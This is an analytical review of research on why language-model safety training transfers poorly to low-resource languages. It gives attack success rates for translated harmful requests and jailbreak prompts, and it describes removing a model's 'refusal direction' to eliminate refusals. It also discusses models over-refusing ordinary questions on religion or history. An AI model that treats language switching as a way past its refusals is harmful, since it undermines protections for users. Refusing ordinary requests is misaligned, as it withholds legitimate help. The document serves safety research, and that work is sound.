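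ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0% with about 15 harmful examples per language. Such a big improvement from so few examples suggests that ChatGPT already had most of the language ability it needed to refuse. With the added jailbreak prompt, the rate fell from 80.9% to 60.0%. Much of the remaining failure probably has little to do with language, since the same prompt had succeeded 72% of the time in English before the repair. Wei and colleagues would class this failure under competing objectives.

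The main experiment had no comparison model trained only on English pairs, so it leaves open whether ChatGPT needed safety training in more languages or just more safety training. The test also used the same ten languages as the training, so it can't show how the model would behave in other languages.

Deng and colleagues varied the share of harmful pairs from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the model became safer but less accurate on two multilingual tests, one of drawing inferences from sentences and one of common sense. They suspect that accuracy fell because most of the training answers just refused and briefly explained why. Fuller answers that explain the danger and try to dissuade the user might reduce this loss. Both tests measured accuracy on general tasks, not over-refusal.

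They also tested SeaLLM-v2, an open model for Southeast Asian languages, and found it safer in those languages than ChatGPT and GPT-4. They attribute this to language-specific safety training, which is plausible, but SeaLLM-v2 also differs from the OpenAI models in its pretraining.

### English-only training that reduced toxicity in 17 languages

The main objection is that safety training in English alone can work in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) showed this for toxic text in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. Yong and Bach also co-wrote the GPT-4 study that attributed cross-lingual safety gaps to unequal safety data.

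They trained the models with DPO on 24,576 English examples, each pairing a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models about 1,000 text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations, in each of 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per opening, and an automatic classifier scored them. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

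| Model | Parameters (billions) | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 | 46.8 | 3.9 | 92 |
| BLOOM | 1.7 | 45.6 | 6.3 | 86 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 | 49.2 | 14.5 | 71 |
| Llama 2 | 7 | 55.5 | 21.4 | 61 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 64.2 | 20.1 | 69 |
| Aya-23 | 8 | 56.8 | 23.2 | 59 |

The reductions were smaller in the larger models, probably because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of those models' parameters to save computing power. Llama 2, whose pretraining was mostly English, improved about as much as Aya-23, a model built to be multilingual. The generated text became somewhat less fluent in all six models and less varied in most. The larger BLOOM model's scores on general-knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages hardly fell.

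They also looked for the mechanism inside mGPT. Using an English toxicity detector, they identified 36 of its 196,608 neurons (individual units in the network) that promoted toxic words. The same neurons were active before toxic text in many of the languages, and some promoted words with related meanings in several languages at once. Directly suppressing these neurons cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English examples had also made them less active in every language, so it reduced toxicity in the other languages by changing a part of the model that they share with English.

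Transfer was weaker for some languages. Li and colleagues could predict its strength from bilingual sentence retrieval, which tests whether a sentence's English translation can be picked out from other sentences by how similar their activations are. Retrieval accuracy in mGPT correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Romance and Germanic languages improved most. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and these four also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining of the 17 languages. The toxicity classifier did not support any low-resource languages, so the study provides no direct evidence about Zulu or Hmong. If the trend continued in such languages, English training would help least in the languages with the widest safety gaps.

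### Whether refusal transfers less well

Defenders of the view reply that avoiding toxic text and refusing a request are different behaviours. Li and colleagues drew this distinction themselves, and the 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues lists as an open question why avoiding toxic text transfers between languages while refusal does not.

There are good reasons to expect a difference. To avoid toxicity, a model only has to make certain words less likely, and any harmless continuation counts as a success, even a dull or irrelevant one. To refuse, it has to recognise harm in a request that may contain no offensive words, and then decline instead of answering. Avoiding toxicity therefore means suppressing something the model already does in many languages, while refusing means adding something it may rarely have done outside English.

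A fair test would train the same model on equal amounts of English data for each behaviour and compare the results in the same languages, but the existing evidence is less direct. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset of refusals in 12 European languages, and concludes that refusal does not transfer reliably from English. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed safe across languages, while smaller models did worse, especially in low-resource settings. Li and colleagues got their transfer in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the advantage of larger models does not simply explain their result, and this supports the reply.

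Other results show that refusal can transfer between languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) removed Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali, one at a time, from the safety training data for Gemma 2 9B. The model still learned safer behaviour in the omitted language from the others. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that safety training in English alone improved safety in unseen languages for models that process both images and text. It first located neurons that respond to safety in several languages, then trained only those neurons.

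In *All Languages Matter* (2023), just adding instructions to the prompt cut the rate of unsafe answers in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%, the best result among the languages tested. Since this took no new safety data, the model must already have been able to refuse most of the Russian requests it had answered unsafely.

Training a model to be less toxic also does not always transfer evenly across languages. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found that training on a small part of the data carried over to other languages, especially those the model represents similarly to the training language.

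The reply is partly right, because ordinary refusal training in English does seem to transfer less well than toxicity training. But transfer probably also depends on which parts of the model the training changes. Toxicity training happened to act on shared neurons, and the targeted methods make refusal training do the same. This weakens the strict claim that a model needs safety data in every language, but not the claim that ordinary, English-heavy safety training leaves gaps.

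### What the view predicts

If missing safety data causes the gap, adding safety data in the missing languages should close it without any new pretraining. Suppose safety training raised the share of GPT-4's clear Zulu replies that were refusals from 24% to the English level of 99%, but GPT-4 understood Zulu no better than before. The attack success rate would fall from 53% to 0.7%. If OpenAI instead improved the pretraining until every Zulu reply was clear, and the refusal share stayed at 24%, the attack success rate would rise to 76%.

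If this view is right, teaching a model a new language without safety data should also be risky. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning safety-trained models on new or invented languages weakened their safety, even though the training text was harmless. The result fits the prediction, but the fine-tuning may also have disrupted refusals the models had already learned, which is a different problem from a lack of coverage.

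This view leaves open how many languages would be enough. *CultureGuard* (2025) offers some evidence from safety filters trained on between 2 and 12 languages and tested on 20. Performance improved greatly when the number of training languages rose from two to four, and less as more were added. The filters performed about as well in unseen languages as in the training languages. A chatbot may need more training languages than a filter, because it has to decline harmful requests as well as recognise them.

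Few researchers now treat safety data as the only cause. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and list uneven pretraining and poor transfer of safety representations as causes, along with too little preference data in native languages. The clearest evidence against the view would be if adding the same amount of safety data closed the gap in languages with plenty of pretraining text but not in languages with very little.

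## The view that pretraining in too few languages limits safety training

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety data alone can close the gap. They gave Llama 2 equal amounts of safety data in high- and low-resource languages, and it improved about half as much in the low-resource ones. They concluded that the main limit comes from pretraining. On this view, safety training can only teach a model to refuse requests whose meaning it already recognises. A model that picked up very little Hausa in pretraining would not learn which Hausa requests to refuse, however many examples it saw.

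Lemofouet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about African languages. They expect methods such as fine-tuning and synthetic data to bring only marginal gains as long as pretrained models lack coverage of these languages. However, much of the case for this view rests on one experiment with one small model.

### Two measures and a test of GPT-4

Shen and colleagues began by testing GPT-4 on requests from AdvBench, the test set that Yong and colleagues had used. They translated the requests with NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model, and used the same model to turn the replies back into English. GPT-4 then graded the replies. A reply was harmless if it recognised the harm and refused, harmful if it engaged with the request, and irrelevant if it was nonsensical or missed the instruction. Two measures follow from these labels:

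$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}} \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all replies}}$$

A refusal counts as following, because the model has to understand a request to recognise that it is harmful. The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant replies, so the attack success rate in the last column below is the harmful rate multiplied by the following rate.

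| Language | Harmful rate (%) | Following rate (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 38 | 72 | 27 |
| Javanese | 34 | 79 | 27 |
| Hausa | 32 | 76 | 24 |
| Maori | 32 | 74 | 24 |
| Kamba | 28 | 65 | 18 |
| Luo | 28 | 75 | 21 |
| Urdu | 27 | 72 | 19 |
| Armenian | 26 | 82 | 21 |
| Halh Mongolian | 25 | 72 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | 30 | 74 | 22 |
| Average of nine high-resource languages | 0.8 | 99.6 | 0.8 |

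None of the high-resource languages (Chinese, Russian, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Italian, Dutch and Turkish) had a harmful rate above 2%. For the low-resource group, the paper's introduction gives a harmful rate of 35% and a following rate of 80%, but the averages in its table are 30% and 74%. Later papers have repeated the 35% figure.

The same measure calculated from Yong and colleagues' labels is much higher, between 47% and 86% in their four low-resource languages. Both studies found a wide gap, but they share no low-resource language, and Yong and colleagues labelled replies by hand, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

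### An argument by elimination

Shen and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta released both as a pretrained model without safety training and as a finished chat model. They used HH-RLHF, a public English dataset of human preferences between answers, as safety data. They translated it into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

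They then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the preferred answers in all ten languages. Next, they trained a reward model on comparisons in the same languages and used it for reinforcement learning. The table gives average rates for the five languages in each group, with Meta's chat model for comparison. Meta did not disclose the languages of its safety data.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | Following rate, high-resource (%) | Following rate, low-resource (%) |
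|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 2 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| After supervised training | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Before any safety training (the first row), Llama 2 was about equally unsafe in both groups, so pretraining alone had not produced much of a gap. Supervised training then opened a gap of 13 points, even though every language had the same amount of safety data. Shen and colleagues take this to rule out an imbalance in safety data as the cause. They argue that the remaining explanation is the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining, which would make the later safety data less effective, but they say only that the gap "possibly" originates there.

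The paper overstates the improvement in high-resource languages by three points for each of the three trained models. It gives reductions of 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points, but the rates in its table give 20.0, 11.4 and 41.8. The subtraction apparently started from the low-resource baseline of 80.4%. The reductions for low-resource languages, 9.8, 2.4 and 23.4 points, are correct. High-resource languages still improved more after the correction. The uncorrected figures also appear in later work. Faruna, for example, cites reductions of about 45% and 20%.

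Shen and colleagues also trained models on one language at a time. Training on English alone cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%, but the average in the other four high-resource languages fell only from 75% to 71%. The rates in low-resource languages hardly changed. This is far weaker transfer than Li and colleagues found when they trained models to avoid toxic text.

Training only on Kamba, a Kenyan language, did not lower the harmful rate in Kamba, which was 74% before training and 75% after. If a lack of Kamba safety data were the only problem, this training should have lowered it.

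### Why a reward model at chance level cannot teach refusal

Reinforcement learning worked even less well than supervised training, and Shen and colleagues examined the reward model to find out why. Given two answers to the same request, the reward model scored the better one higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%. A technique for strengthening reward models raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

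The reward model's scores are the only thing that tells the language model which of its answers are safe. Suppose the language model writes one refusal and one harmful answer to each of 100 Hausa requests. A reward model that is right 49% of the time favours the refusal in 49 cases and the harmful answer in 51, so the adjustments roughly cancel. If $p$ is the reward model's accuracy and every comparison shifts the language model by the same amount, the net shift towards safe answers per comparison is

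$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

The net shift is about 0.27 when the reward model's accuracy is 63.3%, and −0.01 when it is 49.4%. Training for longer doesn't help when the net shift is zero. The language model may still change, but towards other traits the reward model scores highly, such as a certain length or style.

A reward model is built from a pretrained language model, so the same shortage of text can weaken it. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found that they performed significantly worse outside English, with better results in languages that had more resources. In *Relic* (2025), a reward model scored unsafe answers higher than safe ones in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, but not in English or Hindi.

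But the reward model can't explain the main result, because supervised training doesn't use one and had already produced the gap. Reinforcement learning then raised the harmful rate above the supervised model's by 8.6 points in high-resource languages and 7.4 points in low-resource ones. If the reward model's chance-level scores had caused this increase, it should have been concentrated in the low-resource languages, so something else probably went wrong with this training run. A developer could also avoid the reward model by using DPO, although DPO still needs intelligible pairs of answers.

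### How far the experiment supports the conclusion

This argument by elimination is incomplete because it does not rule out another plausible cause, poor translation. The safety data were equal in quantity across languages, but probably not in quality, since translation programs also tend to be worse in languages with little text. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes an open model for 101 languages, warns that NLLB's translations are of questionable quality in some of them. If the Kamba refusals were garbled, Llama 2 would have learned little from them, however much Kamba was in its pretraining data. A reward model would also be less reliable at picking the safer of two garbled answers.

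The results in English fit this explanation. English was the only language with original rather than translated data, and its harmful rate fell by 34 points after training on all ten languages. In the other four high-resource languages, the rate fell by an average of 16.5 points, which is closer to the low-resource average of 9.8 than to the English figure.

Some low-resource languages also improved more than some high-resource ones. The harmful rate in Hausa fell by 20 points, more than in Chinese (17), Portuguese (16) or French (8). Igbo and Mongolian also improved more than French. The average improvement for low-resource languages is small mainly because Urdu improved by only 6 points and Kamba by 1. With only five languages in each group, one or two can change the averages a lot.

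Meta's chat model also counts against the conclusion. It had the same pretraining as the other models in the table, yet its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 57.0%, compared with 70.6% after Shen and colleagues' supervised training. In Kamba the two rates were 44% and 73%. Since Meta's safety training achieved a lower rate with the same pretraining, the limited Kamba text in pretraining can't be what kept the rate at 73% after supervised training. Pretraining may still set some lower limit on the harmful rate, but the experiment did not reach it.

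The harmful rates also cover only a minority of replies. After supervised training, 62% of replies in high-resource languages and 72% in low-resource ones were still irrelevant. These are shares of all requests, calculated from the two rates in each language:

| | High-resource, before | High-resource, after | Low-resource, before | Low-resource, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer (%) | 25 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
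| Refusal (%) | 8 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| Irrelevant reply (%) | 67 | 62 | 75 | 72 |

By this count, the attack success rate was slightly lower in low-resource languages both before and after training, mostly because the model understood less. Refusals rose by 8 points in the high-resource group and 3 in the low-resource group, which does support Shen and colleagues. But both changes are small, and the model failed to respond sensibly to most requests in either group.

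Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have affected their measurements and that they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation. GPT-4 graded all the replies from machine translations. The model they studied was also small, even for 2024, and larger models trained on more text may have learned enough of these languages for safety data to work. Model size affected the results in the RefusEU study, though that study covered only European languages.

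### The comparison with ALMA

Shen and colleagues support their conclusion with one comparison of models with different pretraining. They gave the same supervised safety training to Llama 2 and to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 further trained on multilingual text. ALMA did slightly better on both measures, and they take this as evidence that pretraining on more text in low-resource languages partly relieves the problem.

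| | Llama 2 | ALMA | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | 57.4 | 55.0 | −2.4 |
| Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | 70.6 | 68.2 | −2.4 |
| Following rate, high-resource (%) | 37.8 | 40.0 | +2.2 |
| Following rate, low-resource (%) | 28.2 | 29.8 | +1.6 |

The harmful rate fell by the same 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The following rate rose slightly more in high-resource languages, though extra low-resource text should have raised it more in low-resource ones. Differences this small could be noise, and the paper gives no margins of error.

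ALMA is a poor test in any case because of the languages it learned. Xu, Kim and colleagues built it to translate between English and five other languages (*A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, 2023). They continued Llama 2's training on up to 20 billion tokens of text in Russian (22%), German (20%), Chinese (19%), English (17%), Czech (14%) and Icelandic (8%). They then trained it on about 58,000 human translations for the same languages.

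None of ALMA's extra pretraining text was in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or Urdu. Shen and colleagues say its training covered low-resource languages through Flores-200, a collection of translations in about 200 languages, but Xu and colleagues list training examples only for the five languages they studied, each paired with English. The comparison therefore can't show what happens when a model gets more pretraining text in the languages where it is unsafe. At most, it suggests that extra text in other languages does little to improve safety in those languages.

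### The 2026 version of the view

The most ambitious recent statement of this view is a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that safety training after pretraining can't close the gap alone. The "dual curse" is that speakers of low-resource languages get answers that are both more harmful and less useful. Their diagnosis closely follows that of Shen and colleagues, in which the pretrained model has hardly any gap, the reward model performs at chance level, and the finished model has a wide gap.

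Lucas and colleagues present this as the result of a systematic review of 207 studies. Of these, 189 were only or mainly about English and other high-resource languages, which shows how little research there is on the rest. They count the other 18 as meaningful tests of low-resource languages, although they class 12 of these as medium-resource in their own breakdown. The evidence about causes still comes mainly from Shen and colleagues, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge when they call for independent replication of the key figures.

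The paper repeats the misprinted reductions and adds new errors. It credits Shen and colleagues with results for medium-resource languages, which they did not test. It also says that reward models of any size perform at chance level in low-resource languages, but the 49 to 50% it cites comes from two versions of a single 7-billion-parameter reward model.

Lucas and colleagues make a more serious error in their proposed remedy. They recommend "safety context distillation during pre-training" and say that it reduces harm by 78 to 89%, but the figures come from *Aya Model*, whose developers used the method after pretraining. In this method, a model writes refusals under special safety instructions, and another model learns to give the same refusals without the instructions. The developers added 1,360 safety requests per language to the fine-tuning data, where the safety examples had a weight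 of 3%.

There, the method reduced the share of answers that human raters judged harmful from 89–90% to 4–11% in English, Arabic and Hindi. In Scottish Gaelic, the share that GPT-4 rated harmful fell from 71% to about 10%, though no human checked how many of the new Gaelic answers made sense. The paper's main example of a successful pretraining remedy therefore shows safety data working without any new pretraining.

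This doesn't refute the view, because Aya had much broader pretraining than Llama 2. Lucas and colleagues estimate that low-resource languages made up 50% of Aya's pretraining data and less than 1% of Llama 2's. If the view is right, safety data should work better in such a model. Before its safety training, Aya was no more harmful in other languages than in English, which is consistent with the first step of Shen and colleagues' argument.

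Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 safety filters on harmful content in 50 dialects of English. They chose dialects because these share most of their pretraining data with standard American English and need no translation. Without extra training, the best filter was right 82.8% of the time in standard American English and 67.1% on average in the dialects. Training on labelled examples from the dialects cut this 15.7-point gap to 0.2 points or less. In six dialects, however, filters still missed harmful content 5.6 to 6.4 points more often.

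Proponents of this view take the remaining difference as proof that later training can't fully make up for what pretraining left out. But the same results support the rival view at least as well, because labelled examples removed nearly all of the gap in overall accuracy without any change to pretraining.

Lucas and colleagues name three findings that would prove them wrong. The first is that a reward model trained only on high-resource languages does just as well in low-resource ones. The second is that better tokenisation closes the accuracy gap by itself. The third is that multilingual reinforcement learning matches the gains from safety distillation "without pre-training intervention". But the distillation itself took place after pretraining, so the third test can't separate the two explanations as they intended.

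Their remedy is also hard to reconcile with their diagnosis. They propose small, purpose-built safety datasets and say general pretraining doesn't need a proportional share of low-resource text. But if models fail because they never learned enough of a language, it's unclear why a small safety dataset should help much, whenever developers add it.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Lucas and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on pretraining. Safety data translated from English teach a model what the data's English-speaking writers considered harmful. The data contain few of the caste slurs used in South Asia or the phrases that incite ethnic violence in East Africa, so a model trained on this data may miss both. It may also refuse ordinary questions about religion or colonial history because they resemble something dangerous in English. Even perfect transfer from English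 wouldn't solve this, because the model would apply the same definitions of harm everywhere.

They therefore want the communities concerned to help define harm. One objection is that any common safety standard imposes one culture's values on others, while having no standard leaves people unprotected. In response, they propose keeping universal rules for extreme cases, such as weapons instructions and child sexual abuse, and letting communities define local harms such as slurs. Communities could also withhold their language data and keep control of it, as Māori speakers in New Zealand have done. The proposal doesn't settle who would speak for a community whose members disagree.

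The argument is reasonable, but its leading example lacks support. According to the paper, GPT-5 writes ethnic slurs in Javanese that it refuses to write in English, and declines to explain Indonesia's mass killings of 1965–66 to a student who asks in Javanese. The paper cites Shen and colleagues for both claims, but they tested GPT-4, not GPT-5, and sent it only harmful requests. The lower following rates they found in Javanese and other languages reflect irrelevant replies, not refusals of harmless questions. Lucas and colleagues propose reporting over-refusal alongside attack success in every language, which would provide the missing evidence.

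### Where safety data should fail

If the pretraining view is right, each safety example will help less in languages with less pretraining text. The strong form of the view implies that safety data alone will fail in languages with very little pretraining text, even if native speakers write the data. Adding pretraining text should make later safety training more effective, but the text alone shouldn't make a model refuse harmful requests, because Llama 2 was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages before its safety training.

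The strong form of this view already looks doubtful. Deng and colleagues' Self-Defence worked with only a few harmful examples per language, Aya improved greatly in Scottish Gaelic, and later trials with better safety data have produced larger gains than Shen and colleagues reported. The weaker claim, that pretraining affects how much each safety example improves a model's safety, remains plausible. It is compatible with the view that safety training covers too few languages, since a model could need both pretraining data and safety data in a language.

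A better experiment would give several copies of a model different amounts of pretraining text in one low-resource language, then give them all the same safety training, with refusals written by native speakers. A version that takes little compute could use ALMA, which learned one low-resource language, Icelandic. ALMA was trained further on a billion tokens, about 80 million of them Icelandic, and then briefly on translation. This raised its score for translating English into Icelandic from 44 to 83 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Training on the billion tokens took Xu and colleagues about 18 hours on 16 processors. If the pretraining view is right, the same Icelandic safety data should lower the harmful rate much further in ALMA than in the original Llama 2.

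## The view that models recognise the harm but do not refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which failure occurred, but the two need different remedies. If the model can't recognise harm in Swahili, it probably needs more Swahili text. If it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, a few dozen Swahili examples might be enough, or even adjusting the finished model without further training.

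Aziz and colleagues argue that in most safety failures in low-resource languages, the model recognises the harm but does not refuse. Their evidence is good for some models and languages, but later tests with harder requests suggest that models often fail to recognise the harm too.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The idea that a model can recognise harm without refusing comes from work in English. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the fixed text that the chat format adds between the request and the answer. The activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. When the models answered a harmful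 request, the activations at the first position still resembled those for other harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these signals affect what a model does. They gave it a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations towards those typical of harmful requests tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing them towards those typical of refusals tended to leave it at no. The models therefore had a signal for harm at least partly separate from the one for refusal.

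### The harmfulness score

In symbols, the harmfulness direction $v$ (scaled to length 1) and a request's score $s(x)$ are as follows, where $\mu$ stands for average activations and $h(x)$ for the activations on request $x$:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert} \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average English activation is (4, 6) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8).

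| Request | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| English, harmless | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Swahili, harmful | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
| Swahili, harmless | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

If the model refuses requests that score above 5, it refuses the harmful English request and answers the other three. Yet the harmful Swahili request scores 3 points more than the harmless one, so the model has the information to tell them apart. Lowering the threshold to 3 would solve the problem here. But if the harmful Swahili request had scored only 2, no single threshold would work for both languages, because the harmless English request scores 2.2. Swahili would then need its own threshold, or an extra push along $v$. Real models have no explicit threshold, but pushing their activations along this direction makes refusal more likely.

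The usual measure of how well the scores separate harmful from harmless requests is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If three harmful requests score 4, 3 and 1, and three harmless ones score 2, 0.5 and 0, the harmful request scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Subtracting 3 from all six scores would not change their order or the AUC, but it could put every harmful request below the threshold. A model can therefore have a high AUC in a language and still rarely refuse.

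### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have a separate refusal mechanism for each language. They built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English requests with machine translations into 13 other languages. They computed a direction for each language by the same subtraction, but called it the refusal direction because they measured it just before the model's answer and left out harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer.

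In a test of whether the English refusal direction causes refusal, removing it from the models' activations eliminated most refusals in every language where they normally refused. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect. Adding a direction made the models comply with almost no harmful requests in most languages, but in Yoruba, adding the English direction cut Gemma 2's compliance only from 58% to 28%. Still, models seem to use largely the same mechanism to refuse in different languages, which is encouraging for efforts to extend refusal with little new data.

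This does not explain why the mechanism so rarely produces a refusal in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues argue that it does so because harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two groups of activations are compact and far apart. Each table cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, followed by the silhouette score.

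| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%, 0.50 | 9.6%, 0.39 | 0.4%, 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%, 0.22 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 1.4%, 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9%, 0.23 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 3.1%, 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0%, 0.24 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 4.5%, 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%, 0.32 | 74.0%, 0.29 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

English has the best separation between harmful and harmless requests in all three models. Among the other languages, the silhouette score predicts compliance poorly. Llama and Qwen have higher scores in Yoruba than in German, yet they comply with harmful requests far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If that is right, the score can't show whether poor separation causes the failures.

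### Recalibration in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues added nine languages to PolyRefuse and tested the same three models. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, even where the models seldom refused, but harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, as in the two-number example. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations restored many refusals, but more of it had to be added for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones.

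They then tried to repair the models without changing their parameters. They trained a simple classifier on activations from the ten high-resource languages and adjusted it for each low-resource language with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, the method pushed the model towards refusing. Otherwise, it removed the harmfulness direction to make mistaken refusals less likely. The table shows the refusal rates, averaged over six low-resource languages except in the second column.

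| Model | Harmful, high-resource (%) | Harmful, before (%) | Harmful, after (%) | Harmless, before (%) | Harmless, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 62.7 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 90.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 48.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 | 67.2 | 9.8 | 12.7 |

Recalibration closed about half of the difference between low- and high-resource languages with only 64 examples per language. It closed 85% in Gemma but only 30% in Llama. Qwen and Gemma improved almost as much without any examples in the target language, while Llama became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

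The remaining failures also differed between models. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the harmful requests that still got no refusal as harmless. In Qwen, it had recognised 68% of such requests as harmful, but the push towards refusal had failed. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two types. "Recognised but not refused" therefore describes Qwen's remaining failures much better than Gemma's.

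Qwen's results in Amharic are the most extreme. The classifier caught 84% of harmful requests, but Qwen still didn't refuse most of those it caught. Qwen may be too weak in Amharic to write much at all, including refusals. Before the repair, it refused 4% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so its few refusals did not depend on whether the request was harmful.

The exact rates are uncertain because an automatic grader was used to identify refusals. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 replies by hand and found that most of the grader's errors were replies wrongly counted as refusals. Different graders can also give quite different results. In two tests based on the same set of English requests, Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma refused 67% of harmful Yoruba requests, while Wang and colleagues found that it complied with 57%.

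The repair also worked on IndoSafety, a set of requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. Many of the requests concern local religion, politics and customs. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. This makes it less likely that the method works only on machine-translated English. But IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so the test doesn't measure how often the repaired models would refuse an ordinary question about Indonesian religion.

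### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They also differ from the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, so a score that only detected a few alarming words could still have a high AUC. A harder test would use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill the lights.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran this test by training a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applying it to nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmless requests came from Alpaca, while in the hard version both harmful and harmless requests came from XSTest, an English test set in which safe and unsafe requests use similar wording. The table gives the AUC for some of the languages.

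| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Vietnamese | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The easy test reproduces Aziz and colleagues' finding, but the hard test largely contradicts it for low-resource languages. On the hard test, the classifier did little better than guessing in Amharic. It still found useful information in Swahili and Telugu, but far less than the easy test suggested. Balani and Panda point out that recalibration can work even with a weak signal, so its success doesn't prove that models recognise harm well.

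Bad translation could also produce this pattern. To check, they translated the requests back into English and measured how closely the wording matched the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored nearly the same, but AUC in Qwen fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. This makes bad translation a less likely explanation, though the check could miss the errors that matter most here. If a program translates "kill the lights" with a verb that only means killing a person, the phrase may return to English unchanged, even though the request would sound violent or absurd to a Telugu speaker.

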